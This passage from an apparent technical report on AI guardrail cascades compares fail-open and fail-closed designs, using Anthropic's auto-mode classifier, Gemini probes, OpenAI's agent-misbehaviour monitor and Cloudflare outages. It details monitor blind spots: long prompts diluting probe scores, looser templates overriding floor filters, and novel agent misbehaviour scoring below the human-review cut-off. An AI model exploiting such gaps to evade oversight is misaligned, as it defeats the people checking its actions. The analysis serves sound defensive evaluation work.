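| No | No | Yes | Model Armor uses the floor settings |
| No | Yes | No | Only the platform's filters run |
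| No | No | No | Neither runs |

The second row is the one that can silently remove a stricter check. Google Cloud's *Configure floor settings* includes a sample record of a template that is looser than its project's floor. The floor requires the prompt-injection filter to report matches of low confidence and above, while the template reports only those of high confidence. Suppose both settings block what they flag and the filter rates a prompt as a medium-confidence match:

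| Request | Setting that applies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Names no template | Floor: low confidence and above | Model Armor blocks the prompt |
| Names the template | Template: high confidence only | The prompt proceeds |

In the second case, the filter ran without failure, evaluated the whole prompt and returned a valid verdict under the looser setting. Effective recall falls for all requests that specify this template, but coverage remains 100%.

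Google limits this risk by preventing customers from saving a new or changed template that is looser than the floor settings, so the sample template must have existed before the floor. Google's Security Command Center reports a high-severity finding for such a template, but only to customers who pay for its Premium or Enterprise tier. The template continues to work until somebody changes it.

Sensitive data is an exception because Google doesn't check whether templates meet the floor's requirements for it. A customer could apparently create a new template without a sensitive-data filter and use it in a project whose floor requires one. Google's list of violations also doesn't mention the choice between inspecting and blocking. A template might therefore have all the required filters but only report content that the floor would have blocked. An operator can test both cases with made-up card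 numbers.

A project's floor settings override those of its folder, and an administrator with the necessary permission can loosen or disable the settings a project inherits. Since 21 October 2026, organisations have been able to require certain filters in every new or updated template. Like the floor check, this requirement doesn't change a template that nobody updates.

The third row of the precedence table works in the opposite way. If a request names no template and the customer has configured both the floor settings and the platform's filters, either one can stop the input. This is the parallel arrangement, so a looser tier can block more inputs but can't let through anything the other tier blocks. Google is less clear in the explanation next to the table, where it says the platform's filters apply only if the customer has defined neither a template nor floor settings. It may mean the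 platform's default filters there, while the table covers filters the customer configured. A customer who depends on both should test that both run.

The system in the first row avoids the problem by returning an error when a request contains two conflicting sets of rules. The customer's request fails, but a developer will notice the error the first time the program runs.

The way a gateway assigns guardrails to models can also cause overrides. In AISIX, an operator can group several models and let the gateway choose among them. If a request addresses the group, a guardrail attached to a member model doesn't run, even when the gateway sends the request to that model. An operator can also use a wildcard to attach a guardrail to all OpenAI models, but if someone later adds a model entry for one of them, the guardrail no longer applies to requests for that model.

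In older versions of AISIX, `fail_open` had no effect on two built-in guardrails, which search for keywords and personal data, because these don't depend on an outside service that might fail. In newer versions, the setting also determines what happens to content that the gateway can't read. If an operator had already set it to "true", those guardrails will start letting unreadable requests through after the upgrade. API7 advises customers to review these settings before upgrading.

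## What experiments measure, and configurations they leave out

Operators of a cascade need experiments to measure the share of harmful inputs that the first stage misses, the share that the whole cascade misses, and the share of harmless inputs that the cascade blocks. Few developers publish all three figures, and their tests usually cover a narrower range of inputs than the product accepts.

### A cascade measured after each stage

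Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, runs commands and edits files on a programmer's computer. In "auto mode", a classifier replaces the person who would otherwise approve each action. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the classifier's two stages, both run on the model Claude Sonnet 4.6. The first stage answers only yes or no and errs towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage examines the same material, reasons step by step and makes the final decision.

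Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions:

| Test set | What the figures show | After stage one | After both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from employees' sessions | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised | Dangerous actions allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 invented attempts to leak data | Dangerous actions allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

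This experiment therefore measures end-to-end recall directly, at 83% for the real dangerous actions and 94.3% for the invented ones. The second stage cleared about 95% of the first stage's false alarms, but also about 11% of the real dangerous actions that reached it. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it.

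Adding the second stage lets through 104 more of every 1,000 dangerous actions and blocks 81 fewer of every 1,000 harmless ones. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, then under the cost rule this exchange is worthwhile as long as a missed dangerous action is less than about 780 times as bad as a blocked harmless one. A single block does little harm, because Claude usually finds another way to do the job. But Claude Code stops and asks the user after 20 blocks in a session. With the first stage alone, a session would reach that limit after about 235 harmless actions, compared with about 5,000 for the full cascade.

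The 17% corresponds to nine misses out of 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The 6.6% can't be a simple count, since 6.6% of 52 is 3.4, but it may be an average over repeated runs. The 52 actions come from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards, so the test leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

Some actions never reach the classifier. Claude Code can read files and edit those in the project folder without a classifier check, and users can exempt certain commands. Anthropic considers project edits low-risk because programmers can review them with version-control software. A harmful project edit would still get through, and the classifier's miss rate wouldn't include it.

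### When the fallback is a person

Claude Code also stops and asks after three blocks in a row, so a human reviewer is the fallback. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports how well people review permission requests. A research company recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

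People refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. On these figures, Claude Code falls back from a stricter tier to a much looser one. The real gap may be smaller, because the testers were not working on their own code, and a programmer whose agent has just been blocked three times has a reason to read the next request carefully.

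The study also shows how far the two tiers' mistakes overlap. Auto mode caught 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers caught only six that auto mode allowed. A system that stopped a command when either tier rejected it would have caught 943, or 89.6%, so also asking a person to approve every command would have added almost nothing to auto mode's recall in this test. If the two tiers' errors had been independent, the combined system would have caught about 90.5%.

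The safety company Apollo Research supplied a different set of invented attacks. After Anthropic improved the classifier, its miss rate on them fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Apollo had withheld from Anthropic, the new version caught about half of what the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of what the old version had caught. Anthropic doesn't split these results by stage.

### A discovery rate is not recall

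The final system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* uses a linear probe as its first stage. The probe is a very small classifier whose input is the activations of the model it guards, the numbers that model computes internally as it processes text. Because the model computes them anyway, the probe adds very little computation. It monitors every exchange with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and sends suspicious ones to a second classifier.

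Anthropic ran this system on live traffic for a month from 1 December 2025 as a "shadow deployment", which normally leaves users unaffected. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the full system flagged 0.05%. Out of 100,000 exchanges, the second stage would judge about 5,500 and the system would refuse 50. These figures measure the second stage's workload and how often users would be refused, but not recall, because nobody knows how many of the exchanges were harmful.

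To measure robustness, Anthropic paid outside testers to look for weaknesses. A method counted as "high-risk" if, for more than five of eight forbidden questions, it obtained answers at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

| System | Attempts | High-risk weaknesses | Per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 |
| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 |
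| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 |
| Cascade with a probe as first stage | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 |

A rate of 0.005 per 1,000 measures how hard the system is to defeat, which matters for rare and determined attackers. It doesn't mean that the system stops 99.9995% of harmful inputs, because a weakness is a method that works across several questions, and testers may make thousands of attempts before they find one. The rate therefore can't be used in the formulas for effective recall.

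The differences between the rows are also less certain than they look. If the newest system had been as weak as the oldest, 198,000 attempts would have uncovered 3.7 weaknesses on average, with about a 12% chance of uncovering one or none. Anthropic also replaced half of the questions and changed the payments between tests. The ranking may well be right, but finding one weakness is limited evidence for it.

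A separate test used about 7,000 recorded attack attempts from people whose work Anthropic had never used for training. About 1.4% succeeded against the probe alone. A cascade of the probe and a small classifier did better than the small classifier alone, with a hundredth of the computation. The product rule for cascades doesn't apply here because the system averages the two scores instead of letting the second stage overrule the first. The production version gives the probe a weight of 0.55 and the classifier 0.45. If the system refuses anything above zero, an exchange that scores +4 on the probe and −3 on the classifier averages 0.85 and is refused, although the classifier alone would have cleared it.

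An exchange that the probe doesn't escalate never reaches the second stage. *Constitutional Classifiers++* gives no miss rate for the probe at the escalation threshold used in production. For an earlier cascade, it says only that the first stage flagged the "vast majority" of examples from internal tests. Readers therefore can't calculate end-to-end recall from the figures for each stage.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), a report on the model's safety tests, describes a similar two-tier monitor for cybersecurity. A fast classifier first decides whether an exchange concerns cybersecurity. If it does, a reasoning model decides whether it is dangerous enough to block. The card's description of this monitor includes no recall figure for either tier. The first tier's recall would be more useful, because the whole monitor's recall cannot exceed it.

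The card does report recall for a different monitor, which looks for misbehaviour by OpenAI's own coding agents and grades it from 0 to 4. People mainly review cases graded 3 or 4, so the monitor is in effect the gate of a cascade with human reviewers as the second stage. On 21 real cases that OpenAI had labelled severity 3, the monitor gave a grade of at least 3 in 97.6% of classifications. On 63 borderline cases, it gave at least a 3 in 69% of classifications and at least a 2 in 98.2%. About three in ten borderline cases would miss the main review because the operator set the cut-off at 3.

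### Short training inputs and long prompts

Anthropic cut the recorded attacks in *Constitutional Classifiers++* to at most 20,000 tokens. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested what can happen beyond such a limit. They trained probes for Gemini 2.5 Flash to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks, mostly without any long prompts, and set the thresholds using short ones. Short attacks had fewer than 10,000 tokens. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens and consisted mainly of code.

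| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts too | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Rolling-window probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| MultiMax probe with 20 heads | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 11.4% | 55.4% | 0.2% |
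| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

The simplest probe scores every token and takes the average:

score = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

Suppose each of 100 harmful tokens scores +10 and every other token scores −1. In a prompt of 200 tokens, the average is +4.5. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, it is about −0.999, almost the same as for a prompt with no harmful tokens. An attention probe gives more weight to tokens that look relevant, but it still takes an average, so a short harmful request can have little effect on the score of a very long prompt.

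MultiMax instead takes the highest token score from each of several learned scoring rules, called heads, and adds these scores together. Extra tokens can't lower a maximum, but they give harmless text more chances to score high by accident. If one harmless token in a million did so, a prompt of 1,000 tokens would trigger a false alarm 0.1% of the time, and one of 900,000 tokens about 59% of the time. As a compromise, the rolling-window probe averages scores over ten tokens at a time and takes the highest average, so a single odd token matters less.

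Training an attention probe on long prompts also solved the problem, but it took 22 times the resources. The rolling-window probe performed nearly as well without any long training data. Kramár and colleagues say their findings informed the probes Google now uses in Gemini.

Ordinary language models can have the same weakness. An operator who fell back from Flash to the cheaper Flash Lite would lose about three percentage points of recall on short attacks and 49 on long ones. A test that used only short prompts would miss the larger loss.

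A single overall score can hide the gap as well. Kramár and colleagues rank the classifiers by a weighted error in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack. The attention probe that missed 88% of long attacks scored 3.5%, slightly better than Flash Lite. The weighting makes sense when attacks are very rare, but an operator who sees only the total can't tell that the probe misses most long attacks.

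In one tested cascade, a probe decides the clear cases and sends uncertain ones to Gemini 2.5 Flash. With about 8% of prompts going to Flash, the cascade had a lower weighted error than either the probe or Flash alone, though the error bars are wide and overlap. The experiment measured the cascade end to end, but it measured weighted error instead of recall. The design depends on the probe being uncertain when it is wrong, because Flash never receives a long attack that the probe confidently scores low.

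One of the researchers' tests itself failed open. An automated search looked for attacks that the filters would miss, and the scoring counted a missing response as a successful attack, so the search sometimes produced inputs that crashed the server. The researchers stopped this by counting missing responses as failed attacks. Recording them separately would also show how often the server failed.

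### Other languages and other versions of a model

Language creates a similar gap in testing. Microsoft says it trained and tested Azure's text filters for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm on English, German, Japanese, Spanish, French, Italian, Portuguese and Chinese. The filters also accept other languages, but Microsoft warns that quality may vary and advises customers to run their own tests. The filters therefore give a Swahili message an ordinary severity rating, even though Microsoft doesn't list Swahili among the languages it tested.

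Developers also apply results from one version of a model to another. GPT-5.5 Pro is the same underlying model as GPT-5.5, run with a setting that uses more computing power in parallel for each answer. OpenAI generally treats the safety results for GPT-5.5 as "strong proxies" for Pro, and tests Pro separately where it thinks the setting could materially change the risk or the safeguards Pro needs.

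Using a related model as a proxy for Pro is reasonable for many tests, because the two share the same training. The proxy is least reliable where extra attempts matter. If a model produces a harmful draft 1% of the time and a system generates eight independent drafts (a number invented for illustration), at least one is harmful about 7.7% of the time. Whether the user receives a harmful draft depends on how the system combines them, and that step could just as well make the final answer safer. Only a test of Pro can show which effect it has.

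Probes are more closely tied to a particular model than filters that read text, because a probe interprets one model's activations and another model may represent the same idea with different numbers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* tested a probe for Claude Sonnet 4 on recorded attacks, and a probe for Sonnet 4.5 in the live trial and with paid testers. An operator who replaces the main model has to retrain the probe, and the new probe's error rates may differ from the old one's.

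### The GPT-5.5 safeguards that went unverified

Safeguards can also change after the test. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute tested the model's cybersecurity safeguards and found a serious weakness. OpenAI then made several changes, but it says the institute couldn't verify that the final configuration worked because the version the institute received had a configuration issue.

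OpenAI doesn't say what the issue was. It could have been a trivial mistake in the test version that never affected customers. Even so, the institute tested safeguards that OpenAI later changed, and it had no result for the safety system as a whole at launch.

OpenAI says that the final configuration blocked every verified high-severity cyber attack found in separate campaigns by outside testers. This is useful evidence that the repairs worked on known attacks, but weaker evidence about new ones, because developers can fix specific examples without removing the underlying fault. A fresh attempt by the institute would have directly tested whether the fault remained.

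Configuration faults are an ordinary part of this work. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that bugs in the surrounding software sometimes let harmful requests through during development, and concludes that even a perfect classifier is ineffective if the system around it is misconfigured. It recommends testing the complete system in each environment where it runs.

### How many examples make a test

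A test with only a few different examples doesn't really test a configuration. In *KinyaMed*, Bayizere (2026) describes an attempt to build a classifier that sorts patients' messages in Kinyarwanda, the main language of Rwanda, by medical urgency. A program generated all 17,942 rows of the evaluation set from nine sentences by changing the greeting, the time expression and the closing line.

The classifier may look almost perfect if it classifies all nine distinct sentences correctly, but an error on one may make some 2,000 rows wrong. The rule for approving it therefore counts distinct sentences rather than rows. The rule gave no verdict on 38 cells of the evaluation.

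An earlier version of the rule checked only recall on critical cases, so it approved a classifier that labelled almost every urgent case critical. Recall looked excellent, but a label applied that widely doesn't help anyone decide whom to treat first.

Bayizere also found that the classifier raised no error when he loaded it without its tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens. It returned well-formed probabilities that reflected how common each class was, whatever the message said. Checking the output's format would miss this failure, but comparing the outputs for two messages of obviously different urgency would reveal it. No clinician has validated the labels, and nobody has used the system with a patient.

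The same caution applies to larger developers' tests. Trajectory Labs, testing auto mode for Anthropic, ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models. If none of n independent cases fails, the true failure rate is probably below about 3/n, which is 0.4% for 720 cases and 4% for 72. Repeated runs of one scenario are neither identical nor independent, so the appropriate limit lies between these figures. OpenAI's 97.6% for its misbehaviour monitor likewise comes from classifying each of 21 cases ten times.

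### Whether untested means unjudged

The operator must also decide how to treat a "clear" from an untested configuration, and the Gemini results are the best argument for treating it as no verdict. Suppose 100 of 100,000 long prompts are harmful. The simplest probe clears about 99 of them, along with about 99,400 harmless ones, so the harmful share is still 0.1% among the cleared prompts. On short prompts, the harmful share among those the same probe clears is about a seventh of what it was before the check. The software returns the same value in both cases, but on long prompts that value gives the operator practically no information about whether a prompt is harmful.

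The same experiment supplies the best argument against discarding a probe's verdicts on kinds of input it hasn't been tested on. The rolling-window and attention probes were both new to long prompts, but the rolling-window probe missed only 3% of the long attacks, while the attention probe missed 88%. An operator who discarded the rolling-window probe's verdicts for lack of a test would have lost good ones. The results on short attacks did not predict this difference, since the rolling-window probe missed 8.6% of those and the attention probe missed 10%.

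Stopping every untested input would shut out people who write in most of the world's languages, including many whose messages the filter judges well. Some combinations will always remain untested. Ten languages, four ranges of length, three file types and five models make 600 configurations, and a full test with 100 harmful examples for each would need 60,000 examples. Developers therefore have to assume that some results carry over to configurations they haven't tested.

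An operator that counts an untested result as no verdict records it separately and applies its no-verdict rule for that hazard. That rule may be to let the input proceed, so the operator doesn't have to fail closed. Reported coverage then falls to a more accurate figure, and the operator can see which untested inputs are common enough to be worth testing.

A flag on an untested input should be treated differently from a clear. A system that fails open on untested inputs and ignores their flags discards warnings that may be correct. Keeping the flags and doubting only the clears is a better starting point, but it can also fail. The MultiMax probe flagged every long attack and 82% of harmless long prompts, so a flag raised the probability that a long prompt was harmful only from 0.1% to 0.12%.

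Operators can also measure the effect of a gap in a monitor's instructions by creating one deliberately. OpenAI removed one category of misbehaviour at a time from its misbehaviour monitor's instructions and checked whether the monitor still caught examples of that category. About 95% of severity-3 cases still received a score of at least 2, but fewer than half received a 3. A new kind of misbehaviour would therefore often score too low for the main human review, even though the monitor had detected something.

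A rough test of a new configuration can be small. On 30 independently written, long harmful prompts, the attention probe would have missed about 26 and the rolling-window probe about one. A classifier that catches all 30 probably has a miss rate below 10%. That may be good enough for a homework helper, but an operator whose system sends money would need several hundred examples to rule out a miss rate of 1%.

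## What incident reports show

Post-mortems, the reports engineers write after something breaks, often describe failures that experiments miss because nobody thought to test for them. Two of the most detailed post-mortems about failing closed come from Cloudflare, a company that delivers websites' pages to visitors and filters out attacks. Its filters screen web requests instead of prompts, but they also need a rule for requests that get no verdict.

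### Cloudflare's bot filter, 18 November 2025

Cloudflare's Bot Management gives each request a score that estimates whether a program or a person sent it. Website owners can use the score in their own rules, for example to block likely bots. The classifier that produces the score relies on a file listing the request traits, or features, it uses. Cloudflare sends a new version of this file to its whole network every few minutes.

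Cloudflare (2025) traces the outage to a change in database permissions at 11:05 UTC. The query that built the classifier's feature file didn't specify a database, so after the change it also returned duplicate rows from a second database. The classifier normally used about 60 features, and the faulty file exceeded the software's limit of 200. Cloudflare says the file doubled in size, which doesn't quite explain this, since doubling 60 features gives only about 120.

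Cloudflare was moving its customers from an older proxy (the program that handles their traffic) to a newer one. Both proxies read the faulty file but handled it differently, and the problem spread to other services.

| Layer | What it did | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Newer proxy | Crashed on the oversized file | Visitors received error pages |
| Older proxy, for customers who block bots | Gave every request a score of zero | Rules blocked many human visitors |
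| Older proxy, for customers who don't use the score | Gave every request a score of zero | None |
| Access, a login service for company applications | Failed to authenticate most users | Users without an existing session stayed out |
| Turnstile, a check that a visitor is human | Failed to load | Most customers couldn't log in to Cloudflare's dashboard |
| Email Security | Lost a source of data on senders' internet addresses | Mail arrived as usual, with weaker spam detection |

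The older proxy turned a missing verdict into an ordinary-looking number, like the starting value of 0 in the SANS example. On Cloudflare's scale, a low score means a likely bot, so the fault blocked people. If a low score had meant a likely human, the same fault would have let every bot through without producing an error.

Customer traffic began failing at 11:28, according to Cloudflare's timeline (the opening of its report gives 11:20). An automated test detected the problem at 11:31, and engineers began investigating a minute later. Finding the cause took much longer. Cloudflare was updating the database in stages, so every five minutes the query could produce either a good file or a bad one, and the network kept recovering and failing again. The engineers suspected an attack, especially after Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's equipment, happened to go down too.

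At 13:05 Cloudflare switched two of the affected services to an older version of the proxy, which had the same fault but did less damage. It stopped distributing new files at 14:24 and had installed a good one everywhere by 14:30, about three hours after the first errors. The last services recovered at 17:06. In later accounts, Cloudflare gave the length of the outage as about two hours and ten minutes, without explaining the difference.

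Some website owners bypassed Cloudflare to stay online during the outage. Krebs on Security (2025) quotes Aaron Turner of the research firm IANS, who estimated that several high-profile sites did this for about eight hours, over two hours longer than the whole outage. These sites lost all of Cloudflare's protection, including its web application firewall. If the proxy had failed open, they would have lost only the bot scores. Turner also pointed out that attackers can see from public address records when a site has left Cloudflare. The estimate is one expert's, but it supports the earlier argument that failing closed can reduce screening.

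### The firewall outage of 5 December 2025

The second outage began when Cloudflare tried to close a gap left by its firewall's size limit. The firewall holds the body of a request in memory while it looks for attacks, and until then it held at most 128 KB. Researchers had just disclosed a serious flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. Next.js, a framework built on React, accepts bodies of up to 1 MB by default, so Cloudflare began raising the firewall's limit to match.

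The larger limit led to the outage indirectly. According to Cloudflare (2025), its engineers noticed during the gradual rollout that an internal tool for testing firewall rules couldn't handle the larger bodies. Customers' traffic didn't depend on the tool, so the engineers switched it off using a system that changes settings on every server within seconds. At 08:47 UTC, websites began returning errors.

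The tool used a rule that ran a second set of rules. The engineers disabled the tool with a killswitch, which correctly skipped the rule. But the code that gathered the results was written as if every rule of this type had produced some, so it crashed when it tried to read the skipped rule's missing results. The program had no way to represent a deliberately skipped check. The error had been in the code for years, but nobody had used the killswitch on this type of rule before.

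Automated alerts arrived within three minutes. The engineers reversed the change at 09:11, and traffic returned to normal a minute later, 25 minutes after the incident began. The affected customers used the older proxy with Cloudflare's standard set of firewall rules, and accounted for about 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare handles.

This time the newer proxy worked and the older one failed. Cloudflare credits Rust, the language of the newer proxy, whose strict checks prevent this type of error. Yet the November crash also happened in Rust code, at a call to `unwrap`, which halts the program if an operation has failed. Rust requires code to account for the possibility that reading the file will fail, and the programmer had chosen to halt the program in that case.

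Cloudflare gives a minute-by-minute timeline of the 25 minutes of errors but mentions the firewall's old 128 KB inspection limit only as background, though that limit must have been in place much longer. It doesn't say how many requests had exceeded the limit or whether any were attacks.

### What Cloudflare decided about failing open

In its report on the December outage, Cloudflare said it would replace "incorrectly applied hard-fail logic" in the critical parts of its network. If a configuration file was damaged or exceeded a limit, the software would log the error, then either use a known good state or pass traffic without a score. Cloudflare said some services would probably let customers choose between failing open and failing closed.

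Two weeks later, Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) set out a broader plan. Engineers were to assume that every connection between services would eventually fail, and to decide in advance what should happen when it did. For Bot Management, *Code Orange* suggested letting traffic pass with "a passable classification". That is riskier than passing it without a score, because a customer's rules and records may treat the default classification as a real verdict.

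In spring 2026, Cloudflare reported that the work was complete. Under the policy, which had become more precise, a service that can't read a new configuration keeps using the last good one, which Cloudflare calls "fail stale". If no good one is available, the service fails open if engineers judged reduced protection to be better than no service, and fails closed otherwise. Bot Management would fail open.

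Failing stale would have prevented most of the November damage, because the previous file still worked. This fallback works very well at first but becomes less effective as the file ages. Cloudflare updates the file every few minutes because attackers change their methods, so a filter stuck on last month's file would catch fewer bots while still scoring every request, and no error page would reveal the problem.

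The outages are good evidence against failing closed without limits. The file fault affected all kinds of traffic alike, so the unjudged requests were no more suspicious than usual. Under the cost rule, this favours failing open for a moderate hazard such as unwanted bots. The outages are weaker evidence against a fail-closed policy chosen for a particular hazard, because the websites went down when programs crashed, and nobody at Cloudflare had decided that a missing bot score should have that effect.

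Cloudflare's login service, Access, also failed closed, but Cloudflare notes that no user whose login failed reached the application behind it. A login service that failed open would let in unauthenticated users. Cloudflare's new policy still allows services to fail closed.

Even when a fail-closed rule is justified, the people who do repairs need a way around it. During the November outage, customers who weren't already logged in couldn't get past Turnstile to change their settings, and Cloudflare's own security systems slowed down its engineers. The company has since built backup access routes for 18 key services, and more than 200 employees practised using them in April 2026.

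### Browsers and revoked certificates

Web browsers have a much longer record of failing open. When a browser connects to a secure website, the site presents a certificate, a signed document that links the site's name to a cryptographic key. An organisation called a certificate authority issues the certificate and can revoke it early if the site's private key is stolen, because the thief could otherwise impersonate the site until the certificate expires. For many years, browsers checked for revocation by asking the authority during the connection, often through a system called OCSP.

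When a certificate authority doesn't answer, a browser can accept the certificate anyway, which browser engineers call "soft-fail", or reject it, which they call "hard-fail". These correspond to failing open and failing closed. The security instructor Clausing writes that browsers "by design fail open" when they can't verify a certificate.

Adam Langley, a Google engineer who worked on Chrome, tested how browsers behave when revocation checks fail, using a small program that answered every check with an error. In *Revocation doesn't work* (2011), a post on his blog ImperialViolet, he reports that Internet Explorer 8 and Safari gave no sign that anything was wrong. Firefox only removed its special marking for certificates with stricter identity checks, a change Langley missed at first. Chrome on Windows and Mac showed a warning, but it used the same warning for a more common and less serious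 problem, and Langley suspected that many people would ignore it.

Browser makers had reasons for failing open. Connections to certificate authorities sometimes failed for no particular reason. Hotel and airport networks often require visitors to log in on a secure page and block everything else until they do, including the revocation check. If browsers had required an answer to that check, nobody could have logged in to those networks. An authority's breakdown would also have made large parts of the web unreachable, which would have given attackers a reason to cause one.

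Langley objected that the check fails when it is needed. To use a stolen key against someone, an attacker must first intercept that person's connection to the website. An attacker who can do that, for example by running a fake wireless network, can usually block the revocation check too, and the browser then accepts the certificate. ImperialViolet's *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (2012) compares the check to a seat belt that may work 99% of the time but snaps in a crash.

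In the terms used for tiers, coverage is 99% over all connections, but u, the share of harmful inputs that get no verdict, is close to 100%. Suppose a browser makes a million connections, ten of them to an impostor who blocks the check, and 1% of the other checks fail at random. The browser gets an answer for about 990,000 connections but catches none of the ten to the impostor.

The argument depends on where the attacker is. In 2011 Langley thought the check would work against an attacker close to the website's servers, who could intercept the site's traffic but not the visitor's messages to the authority. He later gave up most of this exception, because an attacker who controls a site's traffic can usually obtain a new certificate for it, and no revocation list contains a certificate that the site's owner doesn't know about.

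ImperialViolet's *No, don't enable revocation checking* (2014) makes an exception for signed programs. A fail-open check still helps there, because an attacker can email someone a malicious program without being able to intercept that person's connections. To block the check, the attacker would also need that second ability, which is harder to gain. So for any screening layer, it matters whether the people who send harmful inputs can also stop it from returning a verdict.

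The software company GRC took the opposite view in *Why hasn't revocation been fixed?*, which recommends a Firefox setting that rejects a certificate when the authority doesn't respond. GRC said it had used the setting from the start without "a single problem". This shows that hard-fail can work for one organisation, but it doesn't address the concern about authorities breaking down, because an authority is worth attacking only when most browsers depend on its responses.

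According to ImperialViolet (2014), GRC also argued that a browser might have downloaded and stored a revocation list before the attack began. That is a fair point, and browsers eventually adopted a more reliable version of the idea.

### What replaced the live check

By 2014, Chrome had stopped making live checks for revoked certificates in most cases. Google instead compiled a list of important revocations and sent it to browsers through Chrome's update system. An attacker can defeat a live check by blocking it only during the attack, but to defeat the list, the attacker has to keep blocking updates from the moment of revocation.

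In August 2025, Mozilla's *CRLite* reported that Chrome's list covered about 35,000 of four million revocations, or about 1%. The list may cover a much higher share of revocations for stolen keys, because many site owners revoke certificates for administrative reasons that put no key at risk. But Mozilla, which makes Firefox, argues that nobody can reliably identify the dangerous cases. About half of all revocations have no stated reason, and some owners may prefer not to admit that a key was stolen.

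Mozilla's alternative, CRLite, compresses the revocations of all publicly logged certificates into downloads that average 300 kB a day. Firefox has used it on desktop computers since version 137 and updates its copy every 12 hours. The browser looks up each certificate on the user's own machine, so it doesn't have to wait for a remote server's response, which an attacker could block. Slowness had been one of the main complaints about the older method, and the median time to set up a secure connection fell from 56.4 to 39.9 milliseconds as CRLite took over 80% of the checks.

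Let's Encrypt, the authority that issues the most certificates, switched off its OCSP service on 6 August 2025. *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life* (Aas, 2025) gives privacy as the main reason, because every check tells the authority which site somebody is visiting. The shutdown also removed the problem Langley described, but it isn't proof that the industry accepted his argument. Google's certificate authority postponed its own shutdown to 1 May 2026 because some customers needed more time (Google Trust Services, *October 2025*, 2025).

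The changeover may have created a new gap. Ristić, who writes a newsletter on web encryption, had warned that the end of OCSP at Let's Encrypt would cause problems for software that still relied on it. A user then reported on Mozilla's public bug tracker that current versions of Firefox, on desktop and Android, accepted revoked certificates from Let's Encrypt. A visitor would have seen a normal website, because the new certificates no longer included an address for OCSP checks and CRLite didn't seem to be enforcing revocations yet. This is one person's account, based on a test page.

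Langley had preferred a different solution since 2011, which was to issue certificates that last only a few days. The authority can then stop renewing a certificate instead of revoking it. McPherrin (2026) explains that because revocation is unreliable, a stolen key can remain useful until the certificate expires, which may take 90 days. Let's Encrypt made six-day certificates, which last 160 hours, generally available in January 2026.

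Short-lived certificates turn a system that fails open into one that fails closed after a delay. Existing certificates still work if the certificate authority is down for six hours, and visitors notice nothing, but a week-long outage makes sites that rely on six-day certificates unreachable. The delay gives engineers time for repairs, but it also lets a thief use a stolen key for up to six days.

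Most sites haven't switched. Let's Encrypt's *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans*, updated in July 2026, says the vast majority of its certificates still last 90 days. Let's Encrypt will cut the maximum to 45 days by February 2028, ahead of the 47-day industry limit that applies from March 2029.

### A severity rating that changed without an error

Operators can also lose screening when a filter returns a different verdict on the same input. On 28 January 2026, an LG Electronics employee asked about such a case with Azure OpenAI's content filter on Microsoft's public help site (Lee, 2026, *Content Filter Severity Downgrade*). Lee wrote that some prompts the filter used to block as highly violent now received a low severity rating and went through, although nobody had changed the company's filter settings.

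Lee gave two examples in Korean, one asking for the latest technology news and the other for news about the situation in Yemen. Neither request is obviously harmful, so the change may have corrected a false alarm. Lee asked whether the filter had become more accurate or less sensitive, whether Microsoft had changed the classifier, and whether customers could see a history of such changes.

A Microsoft moderator replied on 4 February with a summary of the support case. Microsoft had tested the prompts and supplied filter settings that blocked them "as per design", and the customer had confirmed that this resolved the issue. In the summary, the moderator didn't say whether the classifier had changed or why the ratings differed.

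This is weak evidence because it is one user's account, without the original records, and a change in the customer's own system could have had the same effect. Outsiders cannot tell when the ratings changed or how many other prompts were affected. Still, the case illustrates how such a change comes to light. The filter was running and gave every prompt a verdict, so the company noticed the change only because someone there remembered how the filter used to treat those two sentences.

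### Detecting a problem and stopping it

According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*, monitoring raised an alert during an OpenAI training run on 20 September 2026, but the automatic stop failed and staff ended the run by hand two and a half hours later. Detecting a problem and carrying out the response are separate steps, and either can fail while the other works.

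Recall measures only detection. If a tier flags 95% of harmful inputs and the mechanism that stops flagged inputs works 90% of the time, the system stops 85.5% of harmful inputs (0.95 × 0.90), assuming the two kinds of failure are independent. An operator who counts flags would still report 95%. The stopping mechanism therefore needs to be tested separately, by sending an input that the tier is known to flag and checking that it doesn't get through.

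A late stop can also count as a failure. Ending a training run after two and a half hours prevents whatever the model would have done next, but a chatbot's filter that took as long would be useless because the user would already have read the answer.

### Why silent failures rarely reach the record

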